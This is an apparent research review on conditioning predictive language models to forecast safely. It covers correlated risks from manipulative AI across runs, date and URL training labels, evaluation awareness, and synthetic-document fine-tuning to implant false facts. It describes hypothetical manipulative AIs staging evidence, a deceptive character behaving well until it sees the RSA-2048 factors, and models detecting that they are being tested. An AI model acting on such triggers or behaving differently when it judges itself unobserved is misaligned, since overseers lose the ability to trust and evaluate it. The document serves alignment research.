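The risks from separate runs may not be independent from the user's point of view, because the model's predictions might reflect evidence about manipulative AI that the user hasn't weighed. Suppose the user thinks there is a 4% chance that the model assigns probability 1 to a manipulative AI appearing in every run, and a 96% chance that it assigns probability 1 to none appearing in any run. The total risk then stays at 4% however many runs the user makes. If there is instead a 90% chance that the model assigns 1% to each run and a 10% chance that it assigns 31%, the average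 risk per run is still 4%, but the total risk over 25 runs is 30%, compared with 64% if the runs were independent.

Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a manipulative AI would have reason to weaken this correlation. The model's only evidence about the world is recorded data, so if an AI stays out of the records, the model can't determine whether it exists. Some runs will then contain the AI and others won't. This puts a user who makes many runs in more danger, even though the average risk per run is unchanged.

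An advantage of independent risks is that the user can compare answers. If three runs address the same question and each has an independent 4% chance of manipulation, the chance that two or more are manipulated is about 0.5%. A majority vote would reject a single manipulated answer, provided that the honest runs agree. However, Hubinger and colleagues note that the vote only helps if producing a manipulated answer isn't itself a disaster. For example, the model might predict that the AI would use its output to attack the computers running the vote. Voting also uses several runs on one question, which leaves fewer for other questions.

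### Why not feed one forecast into the next?

Some research can't be divided into separate short forecasts, because each step depends on the one before. Jermyn considered asking for research from five years ahead, telling the model that this research exists today, and then asking for another five years. He rejected this because the second request assumes something very improbable, that five years of research appeared overnight. If the chance of that happening naturally were one in a million, a 0.1% baseline chance that an AI was responsible would rise to 99.9%.

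Hubinger and colleagues think this suspicion can only grow so far, because the model may eventually infer, correctly, that a predictor like itself produced the research. That inference is also dangerous, because the predictor the model rates most likely may not be a safe one. And if the model identifies the text as its own, it may predict what it would itself write next. Any continuation would then be a correct prediction, so nothing would tie the output to what human researchers would do.

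The user could avoid the improbable condition by keeping the original dates. The first run's research would be dated 2031, and the second run would continue from there to 2036. But the two runs together would then be a ten-year forecast. If the chance that a manipulative AI appears is 2% per year, the probability that one exists by the end is about 18%. Chaining runs also adds a danger of its own, because a model that optimized for its later accuracy might choose early predictions that make the later ones easier.

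A safer option is for a person to read the first forecast and use it to choose the next question. If the predicted researchers regret spending two years on one method, the next run can start from today and include evidence that they did not pursue it. This passes on much less information than the research itself, but people often change their research plans, so the condition is far more likely to arise naturally. Jermyn allowed this kind of sequence because no predicted person has to consult the model.

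### Do models look ahead when they are given a future date?

All of these calculations assume that a request dated 2031 makes the model predict what will be written in 2031. Because its training data contains no documents from after the cut-off, the model might instead predict what somebody would write today under a false date. Hubinger and colleagues see some reason to expect a real forecast, because training documents come from many different years and the model cannot determine exactly when collection stopped. Developers also sometimes train a model further on text newer than its original data. However, Hubinger and colleagues' best guess in 2023 was that the models of the time mostly did not predict future text.

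Their evidence came from GPT-3.5 models. Even when they explicitly asked for a text from the future, the model tended to use "today" for its own present. They also gave one of these models newspaper excerpts under different dates and asked whether each was authentic. It often judged an excerpt inauthentic when the date was after 2022 but authentic when the date was earlier, although nothing in the excerpt tied it to a year.

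The results were erratic. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and reports of Democratic midterm gains in years without midterms, so it plainly did not check dates carefully. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only weakly that the model treated future text as fiction. They had also planned to use a future date in their "full solution to the AI alignment problem" example, but dropped it when they could no longer tell whether the date had any effect.

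Newer models show a similar split between the date they state and the viewpoint they write from. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the tense of the next verb. The first year for which the present or future tense is more probable than the past is, in effect, the model's current year. Across 13 base models, this was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. Base models therefore distinguish the future from the past, and they write as if the present were the time when their training data ends.

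Telling the model the year hardly moves that point. The researchers trained a small model to use a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that gave the current year, then tested it with 351 different years. It stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Given 2041, for example, it said the year was 2041 but used tenses that fitted 2024. Larger models did somewhat better. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the right year and matched its tenses to it 53% of the time.

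This test is limited as evidence about forecasting because it concerns a chat model's idea of the present. A base model that reads the front page of a newspaper dated 2041 might adopt the later viewpoint more fully. Van Adrichem and colleagues also didn't ask whether the content of a future-dated text was a real forecast. Still, if a model dates a page 2031 but writes it from the viewpoint of 2026, the user gets 2026 research.

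That failure also creates a safety risk. A user might choose a twenty-year horizon because a result has a 20% chance of arriving by then. If the model treats the document as written today, the relevant natural probability is the chance that the result exists now, which may be close to zero. The result's appearance in the document is then strong evidence of fiction or a hidden AI. For modest requests, the same failure could be mildly reassuring, since a model that treats every document as current doesn't predict the systems people will build later.

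### Could training in date order fix this?

Developers could present the training documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts what comes next from past documents alone. A request for next month's news would then resemble the task it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues think this training would quite likely produce models that predict the future. They also suggest labelling every document with its date, so that a user can ask for a document with a later date.

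Researchers have trained working language models forwards in time. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes two families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, whose developers trained a base model on text up to 1999 and then continued training it on later text in the order it appeared. Nearly all the resulting models beat the older BERT and GPT-2 on standard language tests. Kelly and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on web pages in date order, which shows that the method also works on a larger scale. Both projects aimed to keep later knowledge out of financial research, so their results don't show whether training in date order improves forecasts.

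Another paper, *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024), presents models that learn from a series of dated texts and then generate text for a later period. The paper describes them as the first known models of this kind.

A model trained on documents in date order may not learn to forecast over long intervals. In a continuous stream, each new document appears only moments or days after the previous ones, so the model gets a lot of practice at very short forecasts and none at five-year forecasts. The developer could leave deliberate gaps in the stream, but the web has existed for only about 35 years, which is enough for seven separate five-year gaps.

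Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model which can reliably predict a minute ahead could be applied repeatedly to reach much further, with each step building on the model's own earlier output. Keeping the dates correct avoids the improbable condition that spoils the chained runs above, but errors still build up. If each monthly step had a 99% chance of staying realistic, the chance that the forecast was still realistic after five years would be about 55%. The model might also start to recognise its own writing in the text presented as records of the world.

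### How good are the forecasts?

Recent tests measure forecasts over days or months, mostly on questions with few possible answers. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026 and let them search only for material published before that date. All the outcomes were known when the paper appeared in October, so no question looked more than about three months ahead. On a rescaled Brier score, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4. Without the search tool, no model scored above 55.0.

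Polymarket is a website where people bet on events, and its prices serve as a collective forecast. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket bet, six of the eight models came close to the market's accuracy or slightly exceeded it. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. For example, when every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, searching only returned those mistaken forecasts. A predictor of future research would have a similar difficulty, because the most valuable results are often those that researchers don't expect.

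Forecasts generally improve as the event approaches. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tested three models at different points before each answer became known. Their accuracy was 62–65% in the first third of the period and 77–80% one day before its end. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports smaller errors closer to the outcome, for both models and betting markets.

Models do best against markets soon after a question opens. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tracked ten models' forecasts on 150 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American betting exchange, where the typical question stayed open for about three months. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was about 17% better than the market's just after a question opened and 83% worse just before it closed, probably because traders absorb late news faster than the models do. The results therefore show only that the market's advantage is smaller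 when nobody has much information, not that models forecast better over longer horizons.

Forecasting the direction of research appears to be harder. *RAP* (2026) tests whether AI agents can predict which research topics will attract attention. On periods entirely after a model's release, every model old enough to be tested did worse than random guessing on both tasks. These older models included gpt-oss-120b and models from the Llama and Qwen3 families, so newer ones might do better. The agents were better at judging the present state of a field than its future, and searching helped them more with the present. Predicting which topics become popular is also much easier than writing the papers.

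There is less evidence about horizons of years, and the clearest comes from models trained on old text. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes the model's developers as saying that its surprise at events after its cut-off grows and eventually levels off. This may be because little of the model's information is still useful after a few decades. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie describes steamships and railways when asked about 2026, and that it predicts a second world war is unlikely.

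Models with more recent cut-offs could be used to test horizons between three months and several decades. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cut-off year from 2013 to 2024, using about 2,000 GPU-hours each. Asking all twelve the same questions about 2025 would show how accuracy falls as the horizon grows from one year to twelve. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* describes the accuracy of such dated models as a conservative lower bound, since none of it can come from leaked answers. The DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters each, so they would be weak forecasters at any horizon, and a much larger model might lose accuracy more slowly.

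## What can date and web-address labels pin down?

A date typed into a prompt is weak evidence of when a document was written. A page headed 2031 might come from 2031, from a novel published in 2019, or from someone writing a prompt today. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving the model stronger evidence by training it on documents that are each labeled with their true date and web address. The user then supplies a label, such as the Alignment Forum's address with a date in 2031, and the model predicts a document with that label.

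### How would the labels work?

In Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds's format, each label contains a web address and a date between special opening and closing markers. The developer inserts these labels at random points in the training text, some with the address first and others with the date first.

Because the label's position varies, the model learns both to predict text that fits an earlier label and to predict a label from the text before it. A user can therefore stop at any point, add the opening marker, and read off the probability of each date and address. For example, if a prompt contains newspaper reports of a treaty banning large computing clusters, and the model gives a 60% probability to the address of a fiction site, it is probably about to continue a story. The user can then add more evidence before asking for research.

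Because the order is random, the user can ask the model for either field given the other. If the date always came first, finding the likely date for a known address would mean trying every possible date and comparing the results. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, an earlier model built to study machine-written propaganda, which solved this problem in a similar way. Grover treated a news article as five fields: website, date, authors, headline and body. In training, the fields were split at random into two groups, and the model predicted one group and then the other. It could then generate any field from the rest. The fields kept a standard order within each group, so the model had to learn only 32 arrangements instead of 120.

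### Why is a label better evidence than the text?

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that without a label, a model has to infer a text's source from the text itself, so whoever writes the text controls the inference. Suppose 40% of pages that open with the words "New York Times" come from the newspaper's site, and the rest are copies, quotations and fakes. If one in a thousand pages labeled with the newspaper's address comes from somewhere else, the label raises the probability that the newspaper's site is the source from 40% to 99.9%.

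Training also gives the model examples where the text and the label disagree, such as a novel set in 2050 but labeled 2019, the year it was written. Because the developer can keep the special markers out of ordinary pages, no web author can write a convincing label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used a weaker format, putting "URL:" and the site's name at the top of each document as ordinary text, which anyone could copy.

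The developer has to choose between recording a page's publication date and the date when an archive copied it. The publication date is usually the website's own claim, and many pages lack one. The archive date is easier to obtain and, as with a training cut-off, more useful for keeping AI out.

### What do labels help with?

Labels can help a model distinguish real research from fiction. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a serious prompt or the title of an April Fools' post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. A date in June makes a joke much less likely, but LessWrong's web address isn't enough to rule one out, because the forum publishes both kinds of post.

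Suppose, for illustration, that 990 of every 1,000 documents with that title are jokes or stories and ten are serious. If a label with an academic publisher's address and a date in June fits nine of the serious ones and one of the others, it raises the probability that the document is serious from 1% to 90%. The textbook could still be wrong, because the label only makes it likely that its authors meant what they wrote.

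Date labels should also help with requests about the future. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they had future dates, perhaps because the only such texts it had seen were fiction. In labelled training data, a story written in 2026 about 2031 carries a 2026 label, so a 2031 label suggests a document written in 2031. However, the training data contains no correct 2031 labels, so the model has to infer that the collection of documents could continue until then.

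There is slight evidence that labels still work after the training data ends. Grover's training articles came from web archives up to March 2019, and Zellers and colleagues tested the model on articles published that April. Supplying the labels lowered its perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. But the labels included the headline, which probably helped more than the date, and the test extended only one month past the training data.

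### Why keep every training label genuine?

Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit to making every training label as accurate as they can, and to make this commitment obvious to the model. Otherwise the model might explain a surprising label as a deliberate mistake.

Suppose a model expects that, of every million documents it might have to predict, 100 really come from 2031 and one has a 2031 label by accident. A 2031 label then has about a 99% chance of being correct. If the developer had also put false 2031 labels on 1,000 documents in every million, perhaps to get the model used to seeing future dates, that chance would fall to about 9%, and the model would mostly predict present-day text.

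The label in the user's prompt is false, because nobody has collected documents from 2031. Hubinger and colleagues think this should do no harm as long as false labels never appear in training. A model whose camera is the process that collected its training data only has to predict that data, which is accurately labeled and doesn't include the user's prompts.

This depends on the model having learned to predict that camera's output. If it has instead learned to predict any stream of text that resembles its training data, it might expect people to put false labels in prompts, and treat the user's label as false. Developers would also have to keep saved prompts out of later training data, or at least remove their labels.

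### What does a label leave open?

A label gives when and where a document appeared, but not who wrote it or what influenced them. This hardly matters for a research paper posted in 1995, because no AI at the time could have written it or manipulated the people who did.

A recent date on a trusted site gives much less protection. A trusted address cuts the probability of AI text only by about half, to the 11.6% that Visokay and colleagues found on the best-connected sites. A demanding request can more than undo that reduction. If pages with AI text were five times as likely as other pages to meet the standard the user asks for, the probability would rise from 11.6% to about 40%.

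Adding the Alignment Forum's web address to a request dated five years ahead barely changes the chance that a manipulative AI exists and is trying to influence researchers, because such an AI would publish where researchers read.

A developer could add the authors' names to the label, as Zellers and colleagues did. But a byline only shows who the site credits. An AI may still have drafted the paper or suggested its ideas.

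Label errors also limit the use of a past date to documents that people at that time could plausibly have written. Suppose one in 10,000 pages labeled 1995 really dates from the 2020s, perhaps because a program misread the date. A user supplies a 1995 label and asks for a paper on how to stop language models deceiving people. If one in a billion genuine 1995 pages fits that description, and one in a thousand pages from the 2020s does, the model should assign about a 99% probability to the label being wrong. It would then predict a recent paper, which an AI may have helped write.

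### Which experiments concern only training speed?

Most research on labels aims to make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues labelled documents with their site's name for the first 90% of training and used unlabelled text for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of one trained without labels, using a third less text.

Replacing each site's name with a random string of characters left the average score unchanged at 56.7%. A model can use random strings to tell which documents share a source, but not to learn what kind of source it is. The faster training therefore seems to come from grouping documents, and is not evidence that the model understands where or when they appeared.

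The gains also vary between experiments. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that full web addresses let a model match ordinary training with 40% less text, but only on tests that began with five worked examples. Labels for topic and quality didn't speed up training. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gains from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

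In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), more detailed labels for quality and topic helped, but a model given both web addresses and detailed quality scores ended up about as good as one trained without labels. This is mildly discouraging for a format that combines an address with a date, although general test scores don't show whether a model can use both to identify a document.

The same work gives a reason to label a document with only the site's name instead of a full web address. The last part of an address often summarises the page, so a user who invents one ending in "full-solution-to-alignment" is also specifying what the document claims. That makes the condition less probable and an AI author more likely.

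Labelled training is already practical for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put a readable label before each training document. The label lists the type of content, language, subject area and source, but the paper's description of it doesn't mention a date.

### How closely do outputs follow the label?

The experiments relevant to excluding AI change the label and measure the effect on the output. An early example is *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which trained a model on text with web addresses and similar labels. Users could then invent addresses to specify the kind of site, the people involved and the date.

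Gao and colleagues found that labels affected the tone and accuracy of the output. With Wikipedia's address, their model produced much less offensive text. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A made-up address, factquizmaster.com, also raised its scores. The model had never seen a page from that site, so it must have been responding to the words in the name. A label can therefore steer the model by describing the text the user wants, without the model treating it as a record of where the text appeared.

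The most direct test of whether answers follow a label was done with places instead of dates. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" They asked each question twice, each time with a different country's label. A model passed if it preferred the right country's answer both times. Every model received the labels during the test, but only some had been trained with them.

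| Model size | Passed, trained without labels | Passed, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped a little, and model size helped far more. But even the best model failed on about three quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues tested no models above 3 billion parameters, so much larger ones might do better. If date labels worked no better than this, a model given a 1995 label would often still answer from a later period.

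The same experiments included models that had seen no text from one continent, and labels did not make up for the missing text. Likewise, a 2031 label can only lead a model to forecast from what it already knows, because the label cannot give it information about 2031.

There is less evidence on dates. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that putting the date before each training text improved a model's memory for facts that hold only at certain times, and made its probabilities for future changes more accurate. Later work, according to *Beyond URLs*, has used dates to align a model with a chosen year and to choose between models trained on different periods.

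A user whose model follows the label too weakly could exaggerate its effect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi did this by giving each possible next word a weight of

P(word | text) × [P(word | text, label) / P(word | text)]^γ

With γ = 1, this is the model's ordinary prediction given the label. A higher γ strengthens the label's influence. If a word has a probability of 2% without the label and 4% with it, γ = 1.5 gives it a weight of about 5.7%, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%. Fan and colleagues point out that with a higher γ, the result no longer represents the model's real uncertainty. Raising γ for a 1995 label might produce text full of period detail, but it would no longer be a prediction of what people wrote in 1995.

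### Can a user find out which label the model expects?

The opening marker is useful only if the model predicts labels well, and many models trained on labelled text never learn to predict them. Gao and colleagues did not train their model to predict the labels, because early tests suggested that doing so slightly reduced its scores on other tasks.

Training with labels can make a model worse at inferring them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial sentences from 32 possible grammars and labeled half of the training sentences with their grammar. Training with labels improved next-symbol prediction only when the model also received labels during the test. Given the first five symbols of a sentence and no label, a model trained with full labels identified the grammar no better than chance.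 It never completed a sentence correctly, while a model trained without labels did so 81% of the time. Given 25 symbols, both models completed more than 80% of sentences correctly.

A user should therefore supply plenty of text before asking for a date. The format from McDonell and Reynolds might reduce the problem, because the model would often have to predict a label from the text before it. The closest test is in *Beyond URLs*, which trained some models to predict a label at the end of each document. Their average test scores matched or slightly exceeded an ordinary model's, so this training seems to do little harm to performance. The scores don't measure how accurately the models predicted the labels.

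Asking a chat assistant for the date is not a good substitute. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied in most detail learned which year to state as current from fine-tuning on example answers. They settled on 2023, the most common year in those examples.

None of these experiments measured whether a label changes the probability that a model assigns to an AI author. A developer could test this by giving a model two copies of the same article, one labeled 2015 and the other 2026, ending both with "This article was written by", and comparing the probabilities of an AI author. Articles that look machine-written would be the most useful, because they would show whether an early date can outweigh the evidence in the text.

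## What does camera footage add, and will the model believe it?

Camera footage could show some of how a paper was written, which a label with its date and web address can't. A video of a researcher filling notebooks at a desk for six months is evidence that a person did the work. Hubinger and colleagues count models that handle images, audio and video as language models, and assume that a user could ask one for the view from a camera on an alignment researcher's desk.

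A developer would have to film real desks and add the footage to the training data. The user could then give the model a clip of a researcher starting a project and ask what the same camera shows a year later, including the pages on the desk. To predict those pages, the model has to work out what the researcher did in between.

A camera still misses a lot. It can show a researcher writing out a proof, but not whether the idea came from a conversation with an AI the evening before. As in the example of the diamond in the vault, it also records whatever is in front of the lens, including a screen somebody has put there.

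### How much does each extra record help?

Hubinger and colleagues recommend "getting more cameras" when one observation could mean several things. This means supplying more observations, such as the repeat sightings, news reports and signed testimonials for the alignment textbook.

Suppose a model considers a million equally likely worlds in which such a textbook appears online. The book is genuine in 10,000 of them, staged by a manipulative AI in ten, and a joke or a story in the rest. Each supporting record turns up in half of the genuine worlds, all of the staged ones, and one in a thousand of the joke or story worlds. Within the genuine worlds, and within the joke or story worlds, the records are independent of each other.

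| Supporting records | Joke or story | Genuine | Staged by an AI | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989,990 | 10,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 990 | 5,000 | 10 | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2,500 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 313 | 10 | 97% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 49% |

The first two records provide nearly all the benefit, because a joker seldom fools one newspaper and almost never fools two independent sources. Each further record halves the number of genuine worlds without reducing the number of staged ones. An AI that can stage one record can stage ten, so ten sources are no better than one at ruling it out.

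How many genuine worlds an extra record rules out depends on how often that record would exist if the textbook were genuine. If the chance were 95% instead of half, ten records would leave about 6,000 genuine worlds, and the probability of an AI would be only 0.2%. A user should therefore choose records that would almost always accompany a genuine textbook. News coverage of a solved alignment problem is probably such a record, but a year of footage from one particular desk is not, since few researchers would let anyone film them for that long.

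Incidental details in the footage, such as the colour of a mug, cancel out, like the exact wording of a news article, but details that the user insists on do not. Suppose the user tries to exclude ordinary AI help by requiring footage of a researcher who works only with pen and paper. If 1% of researchers work that way, and a manipulative AI would always arrange it, the condition multiplies the odds of such an AI by 100.

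An AI that can get its ideas past a text filter by persuading a researcher to write them can get them past a camera in the same way. This is true even if months of consistent video are much harder to stage than a false news story, and so less likely to be spoofed successfully.

### What would a signature prove?

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the testimonials could carry cryptographic signatures. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with the public key. A camera could likewise sign each recording as it makes it, using a secret key stored in the device. This *provenance signature* lets people detect later edits and confirm which device made the file.

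A valid signature is good evidence against an ordinary hoax but weaker evidence against a manipulative AI, which might steal a key or convince the signer. A signing camera pointed at a screen produces a valid signature for whatever the screen shows.

The user also needs a signature. No researcher has endorsed a textbook that doesn't exist, and nobody else can sign in a researcher's place. A researcher could agree to sign a false endorsement for the prompt. But if that became common and the model learned of it, a signed endorsement would be evidence that the text is a prompt, much as false date labels in training would make every later label weaker evidence of the date.

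A signature also helps only if the model can check it, which takes exact arithmetic on very long numbers. A model that can't do this can't tell a real signature from a random string, so either one adds little more evidence than the word "signed".

### Why is convincing evidence hard to make?

Some facts are much easier to check than to produce. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes was far beyond any method known when they wrote, but a computer can multiply two candidates and compare the result with RSA-2048 in a fraction of a second. If a genuine record from 2040 would include the factors, nobody today can write that record, and a capable model could detect a fake by multiplying the numbers given.

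*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers how a character inside the prediction might use the same number. A deceptive character might behave well until it saw the factors, then take them as a sign that its actions now affected the real world. To test such a character, the user could add a line saying that somebody knows the factors, which a person could plausibly believe. But a character that accepts this falsehood may also judge other matters badly. The character could also use many other checks, and no user can write a special prompt for each.

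Footage can also fail in more ordinary ways. If a video slightly violates the laws of physics, the model may take it for a scene from an animated film and predict the rest of the film. The user could have another AI produce a more realistic scene, but the model might then recognise the scene as AI-made and predict more of that AI's output, which is what the user wanted to avoid.

Better video generators might not solve this. They would make fewer visible errors, but their output would also enter the training data. If a fifth of the desk footage in the collection came from generators and looked exactly like the rest, a flawless clip would still have a one-in-five chance of coming from an AI. Reliable provenance signatures would be most useful here, because they could distinguish real footage from generated footage that looks the same.

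One of the three remedies Hubinger and colleagues discuss is for the user to leave out whatever nobody can forge, such as a complete camera frame from the future. The model then averages over what the missing part might contain. But the gap may itself be evidence that the text is a prompt. If 90% of genuine records from 2040 contained something unforgeable and prompts never did, its absence would multiply the odds of a prompt by ten.

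Another option is to train a *discriminator*, a separate model that classifies inputs as real or fake, and to give the predictor only inputs that pass. The discriminator has to be at least as good at detecting fakes as the predictor is, because otherwise the predictor may detect a flaw that the discriminator missed.

The last remedy is to supply no image. In the paper's example, the condition is that the discriminator reports a dog in the picture, and the predictor infers what the picture probably looks like. The predictor therefore has no artificial image in which to detect flaws. The condition is also less specific than any single photograph, which fits the earlier advice to keep conditions broad.

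This works better for common things like dogs than for rare events. Suppose one desk image in a million shows a complete solution to the alignment problem, and the discriminator wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. Only about 1% of the flagged images would then show a solution, so the model should mostly predict images that the discriminator wrongly flags.

### What if the model decides that it is reading a prompt?

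If the evidence is strange enough, the most likely explanation for it may be that somebody is prompting a model. The training data probably contains many prompts and replies. A user who supplies news reports and desk footage in the hope of getting a research paper might instead get more of the prompt, such as another news report and an instruction to write the paper. A base model makes a mild version of this mistake when it follows one quiz question with another. Fine-tuning the model on the evidence doesn't avoid the problem, because the user still has to ask it a question afterwards.

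One response is to keep the model from detecting that the footage is forged, by using a discriminator or accurate date and address labels. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this can work, because the user can rarely be sure that the input contains nothing that is easier to check than to forge.

The alternative is a model that identifies its input as a prompt and still predicts what its camera would show if the evidence were genuine. They consider this quite plausible, but it depends on how training happens to generalise. Even such a model could go wrong if its camera records prompts. Given a page of unlikely evidence, it might correctly predict that the page would most probably appear in an online collection of prompts. A developer could remove such collections from the training data, or the user could add evidence that the page comes from somewhere else.

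Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a general capability problem, because a model that only lengthens prompts is useless to everyone. Commercial developers therefore have their own reasons to solve it, but their solution may not suit a predictor. Customers are satisfied when a chat assistant answers their questions, but those answers need not be forecasts of what any camera would record.

### How often do models notice that a scenario is artificial?

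The closest measurements concern *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the interaction served a real need, and scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

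Each model's result is how often a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest result, 0.89. An earlier study, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, found results of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

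Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because the questions prompt the model to consider whether it is reading a test. The models' written reasoning gives a lower limit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

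One of their side results is relevant to AI-made evidence. In real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, mostly because of its style. Every model in this experiment rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. The differences remained even after the researchers deleted up to nine of the last messages in each conversation and had the judging model write new ones. If the same is true of footage, touching up the end of an AI-made record probably won't remove the traces of the model that made it.

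Researchers can also look for this awareness inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of six models. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from real ones. But *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

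All of this concerns text, and mostly chat assistants. A benchmark question is also easier to spot than a carefully written newspaper, since real users seldom ask multiple-choice chemistry questions. On the other hand, a user who wants a world without AI needs records of very unusual events, and newer models are getting better at detecting what is artificial. Hiding the prompt therefore looks like a poor long-term plan.

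### Can training make a model accept a false record?

A developer can also try to train the model to treat false evidence as true. In *synthetic-document fine-tuning*, an AI writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assume a false claim is true, and the developer trains the model on them. In this report's terms, the fine-tuning imposes a condition made of many records.

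*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models accept such facts. Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven, and the figure affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. It held to most of its implanted facts both when told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and through four rounds of argument with another model.

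A convincing prompt also made the model use a false fact in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. False facts taught by fine-tuning held up much better, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. A model fine-tuned on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law to physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

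Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and trained probes to tell the false ones from genuine knowledge. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The result for later events is encouraging for conditions on the future, such as a treaty signed next year. A worldwide ban on AI research in 2000 contradicts far more of what a model has learned, so it would probably be among the harder facts to implant.

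The probes partly relied on signs that a text was hypothetical or unusual. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, which may have made them detectable. As Slocum and colleagues note, a model can represent a fact differently without disbelieving it, but a sufficiently capable model that knew about the technique might use such signs to work out which facts were planted.

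This method needs a new round of training for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat as true any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They put a fact before each synthetic document, so the model learned to write documents in which that fact was true. This is close to the behaviour Hubinger and colleagues hope for, where the model can detect that it has a prompt and still predicts as if the contents were real.

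They then tested facts that had not appeared in training, counting a success when the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and results were lower on facts from other collections.

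When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the new model gave in more often than one fine-tuned on that fact alone. It also did worse on the facts a user needs for a forecast, those about events after its training data ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. For now, someone with a condition about the future would probably do better to run a separate round of fine-tuning for it.

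Fine-tuning models on a single fact made them worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, which would matter to anyone who wants accurate predictions. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether various things were real, including the school Hogwarts and a made-up river. The model trained on many facts kept most of its ability to tell the difference.

To check whether the trained model was only pretending to accept a false fact, they looked for words such as "false" and "incorrect" in its internal activity as it answered. These words came up often when the original model wrote about a false fact, but hardly at all in the trained model. Using reinforcement learning to reward answers that didn't mention the prompt raised the success rate further, though they warn that it may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how much it accepts the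 fact. Their models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and they expect larger ones to notice contradictions more easily.

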